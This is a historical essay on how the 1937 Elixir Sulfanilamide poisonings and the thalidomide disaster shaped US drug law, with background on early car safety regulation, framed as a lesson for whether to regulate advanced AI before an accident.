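# How single disasters changed the regulation of drugs, food and cars, and what that suggests for AI

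## Drug, food and car law before the disasters

In the United States, a company may not sell a new medicine until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has judged it safe and effective, and a carmaker may not sell a car that fails federal safety standards. Both rules followed a disaster or a scandal. Congress passed the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act in June 1938, months after a liquid medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide had killed more than 100 people. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused thousands of birth defects in Europe and Australia, Congress added a requirement that drugs be effective. In 1966, it brought car design under federal regulation after General Motors had hired private detectives to investigate Ralph Nader, a lawyer whose book attacked the safety of American cars.

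Scholars disagree about how much the disasters influenced the laws. This matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because legislators must decide whether to regulate the most capable systems before a serious accident or wait for one. Judging each disaster's influence requires knowing what the law already allowed when it struck.

### Medicines under the 1906 Act

The *Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906* made it a crime to ship an adulterated or misbranded food or drug across state lines. A drug counted as adulterated if its strength or purity fell below what its maker claimed. A drug sold under a name listed in the United States Pharmacopoeia or the National Formulary, the two standard reference books, also had to match the book's standard, unless the maker printed a different standard on the container. Misbranding covered false or misleading labels, imitations of other products, and labels that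 omitted the quantity of any alcohol, morphine, cocaine, heroin or other listed substance in the product.

Enforcement began once a product was on the market. The Bureau of Chemistry, the branch of the Department of Agriculture from which the FDA later grew, examined samples. If a sample broke the rules, the Secretary of Agriculture heard the seller's side, then passed the facts to a federal prosecutor, who could bring a criminal charge or ask a court to seize the goods. Either party could demand a jury in a seizure case. The fine for a first offense of interstate shipment was at most $200. Seizure covered goods in transit, unsold stock and unopened packages, so the government could not recover a bottle that a family had already opened.

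The 1906 Act did not require makers to test a medicine before selling it, and it did not ban dangerous medicines. David Cavers, a law professor who had helped draft the replacement bill, pointed out in *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938* that the FDA could not act against a lethal drug if it met its own stated strength and carried no false label. The rule for food was stricter, since a food counted as adulterated if it contained an added poison that might injure health. Cavers explained that drafters could not simply copy that clause for drugs, because many useful medicines are poisons at the wrong dose. The Act therefore allowed the sale of Radithor, a tonic containing radium that slowly killed its users. The FDA's *Part II*, a chapter of the agency's history, lists Radithor among the goods that officials used to show Congress what the Act permitted.

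Makers could limit their legal risk by printing less on the label. "Silence brought immunity," wrote James Hoge in *An Appraisal of the New Drug and Cosmetic Legislation*. Hoge was a lawyer for the trade association of the patent-medicine makers, who sold ready-made remedies directly to the public. A label had to name the listed substances, but it did not have to name other ingredients, give directions, warn of dangers or identify the manufacturer. Cavers reported that some firms deliberately put directions in advertisements instead of on the label, because a direction on the label to take the product for a given illness could count as a claim to treat it.

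In *United States v. Johnson* (1911), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that the Act's ban on labels "false or misleading in any particular" did not cover false promises of a cure. Federal officials had enforced the ban against such promises from the start. The defendant had shipped "Dr. Johnson's Mild Combination Treatment for Cancer" from Missouri to Washington, and prosecutors charged that he knew its labels were false. The Court took the falsity as given and still ruled for him. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes, writing for the majority, held that Congress had aimed only at false statements about what a product was, possibly including its strength, quality and purity. He noted that the Act's specific examples of misbranding all concerned identity or contents, and that Congress had left the initial finding to a bureau of chemists, who were better suited to judging ingredients than medical effects.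 Three justices dissented, but the ruling left sellers free under the Act to promise a cure for cancer as long as they described the contents of the bottle correctly.

Congress responded on August 23, 1912 with the Sherley Amendment, which extended misbranding to "false and fraudulent" claims about curative effects. Makers challenged it, but the U.S. Supreme Court upheld it in *Seven Cases v. United States* (1916). The wording required prosecutors to prove both that a claim was untrue and that the seller meant to deceive, so a seller who sincerely believed in a useless remedy broke no law. Cavers gives the example of B & M, a horse liniment that its promoters sold as a cure for tuberculosis and nearly everything else. The government spent ten years and $75,000 getting the tuberculosis claims off the label. According to the FDA's *Part I*, the agency's chapter on the 1906 Act, officials lost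 several cases against flagrant products, although seizures rose in the 1920s and 1930s. Banbar, a worthless "cure" for diabetes, remained legal.

### Cars before 1966

Car buyers had even less protection, since no federal agency set safety standards for cars sold to the public before 1966. Richard Weingroff's *A Moment in Time*, a series of short histories for the Federal Highway Administration, recalls that safety officials in the 1950s compared safety to a three-legged stool of road, car and driver. Governments worked on the road and the driver, nicknamed "the nut behind the wheel", and left the car to its manufacturer. This division reflected settled beliefs, described in the Federal Highway Administration's *President Dwight D. Eisenhower and the Federal Role in Highway Safety*, that safety was a matter for the states, that drivers could learn to drive safely, and that the industry should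 write its own rules.

President Eisenhower's campaign shows the policy in practice. In February 1954 he told a White House conference that 38,000 road deaths a year were a national problem, though he also described the work as essentially local. He then appointed an action committee chaired by the president of General Motors. The committee was best known for Safe Driving Day, December 15, 1954, when every American was supposed to avoid having an accident. Fifty-one people died on the roads that day, compared with 60 on the comparable Wednesday a year earlier, a difference small enough to be chance. On the second Safe Driving Day, in 1955, 89 people died, up from 81 on the comparable day of 1954, and the committee dropped the idea.

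Efforts to make roads safer did better. Eisenhower signed the law that launched the Interstate highways in 1956, and the National Safety Council, a private safety organization, estimated that limited-access roads had 65 to 75 percent fewer traffic deaths than older types. Deaths per 100 million miles of travel fell from 6.65 in 1953 to 5.06 in 1960, when there were no federal rules on car design. Any estimate of the lives saved by later car standards has to account for that earlier decline.

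Manufacturers, meanwhile, had concluded that safety did not sell. Ford marketed a package of safety features in 1956, but the model sold poorly, and the industry dropped safety from its advertising (Weingroff, 2021). Federal interest in car design extended to the government's own fleet, but not to cars sold to the public. *Passenger safety standards for Government motor vehicles* (U.S. Senate, 1964) is a committee report on a bill about the fleet.

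### Three regulatory tools

The drug and car laws that Congress later passed relied mainly on review before sale, safety standards and recalls. These tools differ in when officials step in and who has to prove what.

Under the 1938 drug law, a maker sent its safety evidence to the Secretary of Agriculture and, by Cavers's account, could start selling after 60 days unless the Secretary refused the application. The Secretary could extend the wait to 180 days when officials needed more time. This system is called premarket notification. In 1962 American drug law adopted premarket approval, under which the maker may not sell a drug until the regulator approves it. The FDA's *Part II* uses "pre-market approval" for the 1938 system as well, which blurs the difference. In both systems the maker has to supply the evidence, and the regulator need not prove the drug dangerous. Under the 1938 law, inadequate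 testing was reason enough to refuse. The difference matters when officials fall behind, because a drug they never review can go on sale under notification but not under approval.

A safety standard is a rule that every product of a type must meet. For example, federal rules require new American cars to have electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels when a car starts to skid. The regulator carries the burden, at least at first. Mashaw and Harfst's legal history of car regulation, *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference*, explains that the 1966 law requires each standard to be practicable, to be stated in objective terms and to meet a need for safety. A manufacturer can challenge a standard in court before anyone has to comply, and the agency then has to defend its reasoning. Manufacturers also get time to adapt. Under the U.S. Congress' *Traffic Safety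 Act*, an order amending or revoking a standard normally takes effect between 180 days and one year after the government issues it. Once a standard applies, the burden moves to manufacturers, who must make sure that their cars meet it, but they do not need an official's permission to put each model on sale.

A recall is the return or repair of products that people already own after someone finds a defect. In a well-known example, tens of millions of American vehicles were recalled because airbag inflators made by the Japanese supplier Takata could explode. The regulator has to show a defect related to safety, and Mashaw and Harfst describe how courts in the 1970s made this fairly easy. The regulator had only to show more than a trivial number of failures in a safety-related part. It did not have to identify the cause or point to a single injury.

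### Two explanations of new regulation

Political scientists use the term focusing event for a sudden, visible harm that draws public and official attention to a problem. A policy window is the short period in which a proposal that previously had no chance can pass. In the disaster account of regulation, a focusing event opens a policy window and a law passes. *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007) describes this account as common among scholars and shows that they apply it loosely, to exposés such as Nader's book, instant catastrophes such as the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India, and slow ones such as the thalidomide births. If the account is right, support for a law should widen abruptly after the event, with consumer groups, newspapers and previously indifferent politicians backing it while the industry resists or keeps quiet. The law should address the particular harm,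 so that deaths from an untested medicine lead to a safety test but not to a test of whether medicines work. Its costs should fall on the industry as a whole.

The rival account is capture, in which regulation comes to serve the industry it regulates. Some scholars have argued that much regulation does this from the start. Law and Libecap (2006), in *The Determinants of Progressive Era Reform*, trace the idea to Gabriel Kolko, George Stigler and Sam Peltzman: firms seek rules that raise their rivals' costs or keep newcomers out, and politicians supply the rules in exchange for votes and campaign money. If this is right, a law's main backers should be established firms, its requirements should burden their competitors most, and a disaster is at most a convenient occasion for passing it. The federal margarine tax of 1886 fits this account well. Dairy farmers wanted protection from a cheap substitute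 for butter, and Congress charged margarine makers two cents a pound plus $600 a year each. Capture can also happen later, when an agency created over an industry's objections gradually comes to favor that industry after the public has lost interest.

The history of the 1906 Act gives some support to each account. Law and Libecap found businesses on both sides. Producers of straight whiskey wanted labeling rules that would hurt cheaper blended whiskey, and the blenders organized to stop them. Patent-medicine makers, and newspapers that depended on their advertising, opposed any control of drugs, while many large food companies preferred one federal law to differing state laws. These disputes repeatedly blocked bills. Then, in 1905 and 1906, magazine exposés of patent medicines and Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle*, set in the Chicago meat plants, roused the public. In Law and Libecap's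 data, 32 percent of senators voted in March 1903 to take up a very similar bill, and 71 percent voted for the eventual Act in February 1906. The votes are not fully comparable, because the first was on a procedural motion and the second on passage, but the increase is large.

Law and Libecap concluded that the press influenced when the law passed, while producers, reformers and federal officials all maneuvered over its contents. They also gave reasons to doubt that the public alarm was spontaneous. Harvey Wiley, who ran the Bureau of Chemistry and stood to gain authority from a federal law, supplied campaigners with chemical analyses of patent medicines and helped the journalist who wrote the best-known exposé. The winners did not get everything they had bargained for, because none of them controlled the agency or the courts that would apply the Act. Patent-medicine makers had fought the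 Act because they feared federal policing of their claims to cure, and five years after it passed, the *Johnson* ruling gave them much of what they had failed to get from Congress.

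## How Elixir Sulfanilamide added drug review to a stalled bill

By the autumn of 1937, Congress had been working for more than four years on a replacement for the 1906 Act, and the House of Representatives had not acted on the latest bill. Then Elixir Sulfanilamide, a liquid medicine from Tennessee, killed about 100 people within weeks. The bill became law the following June, with a new section that required makers to submit safety evidence to the government before selling a new drug. The poisonings clearly led to that section. Their influence on the other sections is harder to judge, because members of Congress had already settled much of the Act and kept arguing over the rest for months after the deaths.

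### The poisoning and the recall

Sulfanilamide was the first of the sulfa drugs, which cured bacterial infections that had often been fatal. Doctors had prescribed it safely as a tablet and a powder, mainly against streptococcal infections. In June 1937 a salesman for the S. E. Massengill Company of Bristol, Tennessee, reported that customers in the South wanted a liquid version. Harold Watkins, the company's chief chemist, found that the drug dissolved in diethylene glycol, which is used as an antifreeze. Jack Fisher, in an article for the American Council on Science and Health, an advocacy group, suggests that Watkins confused glycols with glycerols, which people can safely swallow.

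The company did not test the mixture for toxicity. Its laboratory checked only flavor, appearance and fragrance, according to *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981), an article in the FDA's consumer magazine. Medical journals had already reported that diethylene glycol could damage the kidneys, and a few simple animal tests would have confirmed it. Massengill made 240 gallons, named the product Elixir Sulfanilamide and began sending out 633 shipments in early September.

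Victims stopped passing urine and suffered severe abdominal pain, vomiting and convulsions. Most were ill for one to three weeks before they died, and doctors had no antidote. On October 11, physicians in Tulsa, Oklahoma, reported several deaths to the American Medical Association (AMA). The AMA's laboratory identified the solvent as the poison, and the association issued warnings through newspapers and radio. The FDA learned of the deaths on October 14 from a doctor in New York. An FDA inspector then confirmed that eight children and one adult had died after taking Massengill's product.

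By the time inspectors reached the company, it had sent telegrams asking more than 1,000 salesmen, druggists and doctors to return the product, without indicating that it was lethal. The FDA insisted on a second round, which warned that the elixir might be "dangerous to life". Nearly all of the agency's 239 field inspectors and chemists then set out to find every bottle.

Ballentine describes how slow the search was. Staff went through 20,000 sales slips at a single establishment. A salesman in Texas revealed where his stock had gone only after state authorities jailed him. Some druggists had sold the elixir without a prescription to people whose names they did not know, and one prescription in East St. Louis identified the patient only as "Betty Jane, 9 months old". A South Carolina doctor told an inspector that he had given the elixir to five people and that none had died, when in fact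 four of his patients had. The inspector heard otherwise in town and followed a dead man's sister to his grave, where the family had by custom left his medicines, including a bottle with the doctor's label.

The searchers recovered 234 gallons and one pint of the 240 gallons, so people had consumed just under six. *Commemorating the 80th anniversary of the Passage of the 1938 Food, Drug* (Junod, 2018), a talk by an FDA historian, cites an estimate that more than 4,000 people could have died if patients had drunk all of it. Scaling the actual deaths up by volume gives about the same number, so the estimate is a worst case that assumes buyers would have kept taking the elixir and that it would have killed at the same rate.

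The FDA had a weak legal basis for intervening, because selling a poisonous drug did not in itself violate the 1906 Act. But "elixir" meant a solution containing alcohol, and Massengill's product contained none, so the government made 25 seizures for misbranding. Ballentine concludes that if the company had called the product a "solution", the FDA would have had no authority to ensure its recovery and many more people would probably have died. The legal point is sound, but the effect on deaths is less certain. The company had begun its own recall before the inspectors arrived, the AMA had already warned the public, and state officials were helping with the search. Misbranding also did not allow inspectors to seize opened bottles, which they had to recover by persuasion.

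Massengill paid a fine of $26,000, which Junod describes as the largest ever imposed under the 1906 Act. The maximum for a first offense was $200, so the fine must have covered many separate violations. Watkins killed himself. The company's owner, Samuel Massengill, expressed regret but denied responsibility, saying that his firm had supplied "a legitimate professional demand" and could not have foreseen the results.

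### How many people died

Published death counts range from 41 to 107. The lowest is from Time's *Fatal Remedy*, written while the search was still under way. Cavers, writing within about a year of the Act's passage, gave at least 73 and perhaps more than 90. Ballentine gives "more than 100", and Junod gives 107. The medical history *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act* (1995) counts 105 patients who died from taking the drug as treatment. US Deadly Events' *1937 — Sep-Oct, Elixir Sulfanilamide poisoning due to addition of diethylene glycol*, a compilation of state and local figures, gives a range of 98 to 106 and a final estimate of 105 or 106.

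The best figure for the death toll is 105, which matches the state-by-state count. Early totals were bound to be low because some doctors were hiding cases. The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937* divides the 105 into 71 adults and 34 children. By these numbers, about a third of the dead were children, although ACSH states, and people often assume, that most were.

### A bill without drug review

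Work on the new law started inside the Roosevelt administration soon after it took office in 1933. Cavers credits Rexford Tugwell, the assistant secretary of agriculture, who asked Walter Campbell, the head of the FDA, whether the 1906 Act was adequate. In Junod's version, Campbell went to see Tugwell about a routine letter on lead arsenate, an insecticide that left residues on fruit. He used the meeting to describe the Act's other failings and left with permission to draft a replacement.

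The drafting group started in late March 1933. Its members were mainly FDA officials and Department of Agriculture lawyers, along with Cavers and two other outside lawyers. Their task was to revise the law but keep its system of enforcement after sale. Cavers thought a licensing system would have protected consumers much better. But he judged from the bill's later troubles that anything more ambitious "would not have been politically practicable", and he doubted that anyone could yet solve the scientific problems of licensing all such products. The group's draft banned drugs that were dangerous when used as the label directed. This would have closed the worst gap in the 1906 Act, but officials would still have had to discover the danger after the drug was on sale.

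Senator Royal Copeland of New York, a physician who had once run New York City's health department, introduced the bill in June 1933. He later admitted he had not read all of it. The drafters had met drug and food industry representatives in April without showing them a text. Cavers came to think this was a mistake because it created a suspicion that never went away. Opponents called the measure the "Tugwell Bill" and exploited dislike of Tugwell, whom many businessmen saw as the most alarming of Roosevelt's advisers. Some hinted that the drafters were taking suggestions from the Comintern, the Soviet-led organization of communist parties.

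Cavers believed that some new law was always likely. Most firms in these industries depended on consumer goodwill built up by years of advertising, and publicly defeating a safety bill could have damaged that goodwill. Their trade associations therefore concentrated on narrowing the bill. They won many concessions in committee, and three disputes lasted almost until the end.

One dispute was over multiple seizures. When the FDA believed that a product was dangerous or a gross fraud, it seized stocks in many places at once, and the maker had to defend each case in a different court, often far from home. The patent-medicine makers' trade association wanted this power cut back. In April 1935 Senator Josiah Bailey of North Carolina, whose state was home to the Vick Chemical Company, proposed limiting the government to a single seizure in misbranding cases unless it could show that the product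 was "imminently dangerous to health". The Senate agreed by 44 votes to 29. Few patent medicines were poisons, so the exception would seldom have applied. Cavers pointed out that a product could kill without being poisonous. A diabetic who took Banbar, a weed extract sold as a diabetes cure, instead of insulin would die.

The parties also disagreed over who should police advertising. Radio had given sellers a new way around the 1906 Act's rules on labels. Junod cites Crazy Water Crystals, a laxative salt with an almost blank label, which its promoters advertised for arthritis, high blood pressure and kidney trouble. The drafters wanted the FDA to control such advertising. The Federal Trade Commission, which regulated business practices, already had jurisdiction over advertising and did not want to share it. Patent-medicine makers preferred the commission, whose main sanction was an order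 to stop making the claim.

The third dispute concerned lead arsenate, which growers sprayed on their apples. The FDA tried to keep heavily contaminated fruit off the market, but in contested cases it had to persuade a jury that a tiny residue was dangerous, which was very difficult. The bill gave the government's residue limits the force of law, so prosecutors would have to prove only that a shipment exceeded the limit. The growers responded by demanding that judges be free to reject the limits based on their own reading of the science. This change would also have weakened the department's other regulations under the Act.

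The advertising dispute defeated the bill in 1936. The House passed a version on June 19 that left advertising to the Federal Trade Commission. When the two chambers could not agree, Copeland hurriedly wrote a compromise that gave the FDA authority only over advertising that affected health, and the Senate accepted it. In the House, late on June 20, a Tennessee representative asked members whether they wanted to hand the matter to Tugwell or leave it with the commission, where a former colleague served. Sam Rayburn, the majority leader, complained that in 23 years in Congress he had never seen anyone lobby harder than the commissioners had. The House rejected the compromise by 190 votes to 70. The Senate passed the bill again in March 1937, but the House did not act on it before the poisonings or during the short special session that followed.

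### What the deaths changed

Time's report on the poisonings said that the failed bill would have made Massengill liable to federal prosecution. Cavers thought it "quite possible" that the disaster would have happened even if Congress had passed any of the earlier versions, including the original. Both can be true. The earlier versions would have made the elixir illegal and given the FDA a proper basis for seizing it, but officials would still have learned that it was poisonous from reports of deaths. Preventing a repetition required someone to examine the evidence before a drug was sold, a step the drafters had left out.

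Both houses asked the Secretary of Agriculture, Henry Wallace, to report on the deaths, and Copeland introduced a short separate bill, S. 3073, during the special session. It prohibited interstate shipment of any drug "not generally recognized as safe for use" as labeled unless the Secretary had notified the maker that he had found it not unsafe. Representative Virgil Chapman of Kentucky, who had chaired the House hearings in 1935, introduced a similar but more complete bill, H.R. 9341. The House committee put Chapman's text, with minor changes, into the main bill in the spring of 1938. The proposal would have seemed hopeless in 1933, but it met almost no resistance, and the Senate passed Copeland's version without debate on May 5.

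The procedure that became law was weaker than Copeland's in one respect. His bill would have kept a drug off the market until the Secretary made a finding, which amounts to premarket approval. The Act instead adopted premarket notification, which gave the Secretary 60 days, extendable to 180, to object. That remained the rule until 1962.

The application itself was demanding. A maker had to submit full reports of its safety investigations, a list of the drug's components, a statement of its composition, a description of its manufacturing methods and controls, the proposed labeling, and samples if officials wanted them. After a hearing, the Secretary could refuse the application on any of four grounds:

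- the safety tests were inadequate
- the tests showed that the drug was unsafe or failed to show that it was safe
- the manufacturing process could not maintain the drug's quality
- there was too little information to judge its safety

An application for Elixir Sulfanilamide would have failed on the first ground, because the company had done no safety tests. The Secretary could also suspend a drug already on sale if new evidence showed it was unsafe or if its application contained untrue statements.

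A maker could appeal to a federal district court, but the court had to accept the Secretary's factual findings if substantial evidence supported them. Although the apple growers had spent years resisting this rule for residue limits, it passed in the new-drug section without a comparable fight. Most of the Act took effect a year after the President signed it, but the new-drug section applied immediately.

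The section set no rules for testing drugs on people. It exempted drugs that qualified experts were using experimentally, and the libertarian Cato Institute's *Politics Policy Analysis* notes that the FDA hardly supervised those tests. The section also required evidence only of safety, though the FDA found it could not ignore effectiveness. George Larrick, a later head of the agency, told Congress in 1964 that under a dictionary definition of safety the FDA would have had to ban nitroglycerin, insulin and sulfanilamide itself. Even so, *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act* describes how the section changed the FDA's work. Before 1938 the agency had mainly pursued bad drugs already on sale, and afterwards it was increasingly involved in evaluating new ones.

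The deaths made much less difference to the older disputes. In January 1938, about three months after the poisonings, the House voted 107 to 10 to give the Federal Trade Commission control of food, drug and cosmetic advertising through a separate law. Some members tried to add fines for false advertisements but failed, partly because the commission opposed the fines. The Senate agreed in March, which ended any chance of the FDA controlling advertising.

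The apple growers nearly ruined the bill. They persuaded the House committee to let anyone affected by a regulation sue to block it in any of more than 80 federal district courts, so that a single adverse ruling could stop enforcement nationwide. Wallace wrote that keeping the 1906 Act would be better than passing the bill with this provision. The House passed it anyway on June 1, 1938. "Apples outweighed arguments," Cavers wrote. Negotiators from the two chambers then softened the provision and weakened the limit on multiple seizures so much that Cavers considered the limit harmless. The House gave final approval on June 13, Copeland died of overwork four days later, and Roosevelt signed the Act on June 25.

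### Was there a public outcry?

According to the FDA's *Part II*, public outcry after the deaths reshaped the drug provisions and pushed the bill through Congress. Ballentine quotes a mother who wrote to President Roosevelt about her daughter's death and asked him to stop sales of drugs "that will take little lives". ACSH reports that mothers in Oklahoma and neighboring states sent similar letters and that women's organizations supported the strongest possible law.

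Cavers, who knew many of the people involved, remembered the period differently. He was most struck that the Act never attracted widespread public attention. In five years the *New York Times* put the bill on its front page once, because of a disturbance in the Senate galleries. He could name only three important newspapers that had consistently supported it. He blamed publishers' fear of losing advertising revenue and Roosevelt's reluctance to make the bill a priority. Five months after the Act passed, consumer organizations were still writing to the FDA to ask what had become of the bill, which suggests that public pressure had not forced it through Congress.

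Some of this conflict disappears if the deaths and the bill are treated as separate news stories. Newspapers and radio covered the poisonings and the search for the bottles, sometimes with reporters traveling alongside the inspectors. The bill got far less attention, although *Time* at least connected the two. The deaths may also have strengthened the case of the women's organizations, which had supported the bill since 1933. In March 1937, six months before the first shipment of elixir, fourteen of them jointly criticized the weakened version that the Senate had just passed.

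The behavior of Congress does not suggest great public pressure either. Members accepted the new-drug section readily, but in the same months they gave the advertisers and the apple growers much of what they wanted. Settling the dispute over advertising may have done as much as the deaths to get the bill moving. That dispute had killed the bill in 1936. A separate law settled it in March 1938, and the House committee reported the bill the next month. Ballentine's judgment that the deaths "hastened" the Act fits this sequence better than the claim that they caused it. Junod gives the deaths more weight, doubting that the law could have passed at all without public support. She also shows that its supporters kept looking for ways to apply pressure. Ruth Lamb, the FDA's education officer, had sold the film rights to her book about dangerous products. When the bill seemed to be stalling in the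 Senate, a rumor spread that Shirley Temple might play a child killed by the elixir. Lamb hinted that someone had invented the film to frighten opponents, and she recalled one senator cursing about it on the Senate floor. Junod does not vouch for the story.

In *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation*, the political scientists Daniel Carpenter and Gisela Sin use the 1938 Act to test the idea that tragedies produce regulation against capture theory. They worked from Copeland's papers and the records of the FDA, the AMA and the congressional committees. Carpenter later named the sulfanilamide tragedy as the main cause of drug review before sale, in a radio interview for WNYC Studios' *The Life and Times of the FDA*. His claim concerns the Act's new-drug section, and Cavers agreed with him on that point.

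Carpenter's later history of the FDA, *Reputation and Power* (2010), also explains how the deaths became a national issue. "The Conquering Bureaucracy," Keith Whittington's review of the book in *Reason*, recounts that the press at first played down the poisonings as a case of Black southerners taking a treatment for venereal disease. Early reports from the AMA and Massengill encouraged this by stressing that one group of victims had seen a "Negro" doctor. The coverage changed after Wallace distributed photographs of a six-year-old white girl who had died after her mother gave her the elixir for a sore throat. FDA officials then argued that no new drug should go on sale without a government license.

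Officials who had wanted a stronger law since 1933 chose which victim the public saw and told Congress what the remedy should be. Their role fits neither explanation in the last section very well. Capture theory would predict that established drug companies wrote the new-drug section, but they did not, and voters did not simply demand it. In the same weeks, Campbell had argued that the elixir was only one example. He said another new drug, dinitrophenol, had been killing and blinding people for several years and was still doing so.

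## How thalidomide carried a law about whether drugs work

The 1938 Act let a company sell a new drug unless officials objected within a set time. Under that rule the FDA kept the sedative thalidomide off the American market in 1960 and 1961, while it was damaging thousands of unborn children in other countries. Congress still passed a much stricter drug law in October 1962, years before Britain and West Germany, which had far more victims, passed comparable laws. The American law's main new rule, the efficacy requirement, made companies prove that a drug works as well as that it is safe, although thalidomide did work as a sedative. The requirement came from a bill that Senator Estes Kefauver of Tennessee had developed from an inquiry into drug prices. The bill was failing until a newspaper reported how narrowly the country had avoided the disaster.

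### How doctors found the harm

The West German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide widely in 1957 as a sleeping pill. Its own trials had given mixed results, according to EBSCO's *Thalidomide Tragedy Prompts Passage of the Kefauver-Harris Amendment*, but the company assured doctors that the drug was completely safe. The main attraction was that an overdose seemed almost harmless, whereas an overdose of barbiturates, the usual sleeping pills, could kill. Grünenthal and its partners eventually sold the drug in 46 countries. UChicago Medicine's *How a courageous physician-scientist saved the U.S. from a birth-defects catastrophe* reports that West Germans were taking a million doses a day by 1960. Doctors also recommended it for morning sickness, and the scientific review *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis* says that physicians handed sample packets to pregnant patients. The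 American company Smith, Kline and French had declined to license thalidomide in the 1950s because it failed to put animals to sleep.

Nerve damage was the first serious side effect doctors noticed. Some long-term users developed a painful tingling in their hands and feet, which could be permanent. German journals reported cases in 1960, and West Germany began requiring a prescription.

The damage to unborn children took longer to recognize. When a woman took the drug early in pregnancy, nobody could see the result until the birth months later. Doses that injured the fetus did little to the mother beyond making her drowsy, so she had no reason to suspect the pills. The drug's popularity also reassured people. In 1961 a representative of the American firm that wanted to sell it argued that so many people were using it that any problem in pregnancy would already have come to light.

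Widukind Lenz, a pediatrician in Hamburg, noticed in early 1961 that more babies were being born with phocomelia, a rare condition in which hands grow almost directly from the shoulders or feet from the hips. He sent questionnaires to the parents and their doctors, and about 20 percent of the mothers reported taking thalidomide. When he asked the parents about the drug by name, half reported it, according to Tantibanchachai's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*. Mothers had evidently forgotten the pills or thought them too trivial to mention. Lenz told Grünenthal of his suspicion on November 15, 1961 and announced it at a medical meeting five days later. William McBride, an obstetrician in Australia, independently noticed the same pattern among his patients and reported it to the drug's British distributor. Grünenthal withdrew the drug in West Germany before the end of the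 month.

Frances Kelsey, the FDA medical officer who reviewed thalidomide, later described how close another German researcher had come to the answer. H. Weicker wrote to hospitals in the United States asking whether they had also seen more of these births, and only Cincinnati reported any. Weicker wrongly believed that thalidomide was on sale throughout the United States, so he reasoned that if it were the cause, American cases should have been common. The drug was not on sale in the country, but the company distributing it to doctors for testing was based in Cincinnati.

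Estimates of how many babies thalidomide damaged worldwide range from about 8,000 to more than 10,000. Time's *Medicine* column put the number close to 8,000 in August 1962, and John Swann, the FDA's historian, put it at 8,000 to 10,000 in the FDA's *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962*. These figures cover live births. UChicago Medicine says another 5,000 to 7,000 babies may have died in the womb, but nobody can check that number closely because some women miscarried before they knew they were pregnant. EBSCO places more than 5,000 of the births in West Germany and several hundred each in Britain, Australia, Canada and Japan.

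### Frances Kelsey and the 60-day limit

The William S. Merrell Company of Cincinnati applied in September 1960 to sell thalidomide in the United States as Kevadon. Kelsey, a physician and pharmacologist, had joined the FDA the month before. As a student in 1937, she had worked in the Chicago laboratory that helped trace the Elixir Sulfanilamide deaths to its solvent. In her recollections, published by the FDA, she said her supervisors gave her the application because sleeping pills seemed easy and she was the newest reviewer.

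If the reviewers found nothing wrong within 60 days, or forgot the deadline, Merrell could start selling thalidomide. Staff sent a reminder on the fifty-ninth day, but Kelsey had heard that reviewers had still missed the deadline for one application. Reviewers could get more time by declaring an application incomplete and listing what was missing. The company then had to resubmit it. At the time, the FDA had about a dozen medical officers reviewing new drugs, several of them half-time.

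All three people who reviewed Kevadon found problems. Lee Geismar, the chemist, read German and caught mistakes in Merrell's translations of the original studies. Jiro Oyama, the pharmacologist, asked whether animals had tolerated huge doses only because they absorbed little of the drug. Kelsey examined the human evidence, about thirty doctors' reports, and judged many of them closer to testimonials than to scientific studies. She found the company's claims "too glowing" for the evidence. Her husband, a pharmacologist at the National Institutes of Health, called one part of the submission "meaningless pseudoscientific jargon".

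In early 1961 Kelsey read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* from a doctor, Leslie Florence, whose patients had developed nerve damage after months on thalidomide. She asked Merrell for more evidence of safety and for a check on patients who had taken the drug for long periods. Joseph Murray, the Merrell executive handling the application, had seen Florence's letter but had not mentioned it until she asked. In May she wrote to him that the company had apparently known of the problem without "forthrightly" disclosing it. Murray complained that her letter was somewhat libelous to her superior, who supported her.

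The nerve damage led Kelsey to ask about pregnancy. She reasoned that a drug able to injure an adult's nerves in a few months might injure a fetus exposed for longer. She had seen in wartime research on malaria drugs that a fetus could respond differently from an adult, and pediatricians at the FDA were worried about several medicines that had harmed newborns. Merrell's only study in pregnancy covered women in the last weeks, who took the drug to help them sleep. The company refused to do another and offered instead to warn on the label that nobody knew whether the drug was safe for pregnant women. It kept pressing for a decision, partly because sedatives sold best at Christmas and it was about to miss a second season.

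Kelsey treated missing evidence as a reason to refuse the application, which the 1938 Act allowed. By UChicago Medicine's count, she sent it back four times. A less careful reviewer could have let the drug through in November 1960, a year before Grünenthal withdrew it in Germany. Kelsey did not predict missing limbs. She said that her objections were "really on theoretical grounds" and that she was surprised when Murray telephoned on November 30, 1961 to report the German withdrawal. Merrell formally withdrew its application on March 8, 1962.

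### Kevadon reached 20,000 Americans anyway

The 1938 Act did not stop a company from sending an unapproved drug to doctors for testing. Merrell's application named thirty or forty investigators, and the FDA assumed the list was nearly complete. But Merrell had sent about 2.5 million tablets to more than 1,200 doctors, who gave them to as many as 20,000 patients. EBSCO states that no company had previously sent an experimental drug to more than 200 doctors or 5,000 patients.

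Most of this was marketing. Merrell's salesmen told doctors that approval was close and that they need not bother much with records. Patients usually got the pills in containers labeled only with a dose. That was ordinary even for approved drugs; the American Institute of the History of Pharmacy's *Remembering Pharmacy's Past* notes that prescription labels of the period seldom named the medicine. As a result, many women did not know they had taken thalidomide or that it was experimental.

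The FDA was slow to discover this. Merrell wrote to only a limited number of doctors in December 1961, and the agency did not check. Kelsey said officials believed the company had the trials under control. They became more concerned in April, when Helen Taussig, a pediatric heart specialist at Johns Hopkins University, came back from six weeks in Germany. One of her former trainees worked at the FDA, and on April 6 he and Kelsey drove to Taussig's home in Baltimore to see her photographs and case histories. Five days later, more than four months after Murray's call, the agency asked Merrell for the name of every doctor who had received the drug. Inspectors then began visiting more than 1,000 of them to collect leftover tablets and ask about pregnant patients.

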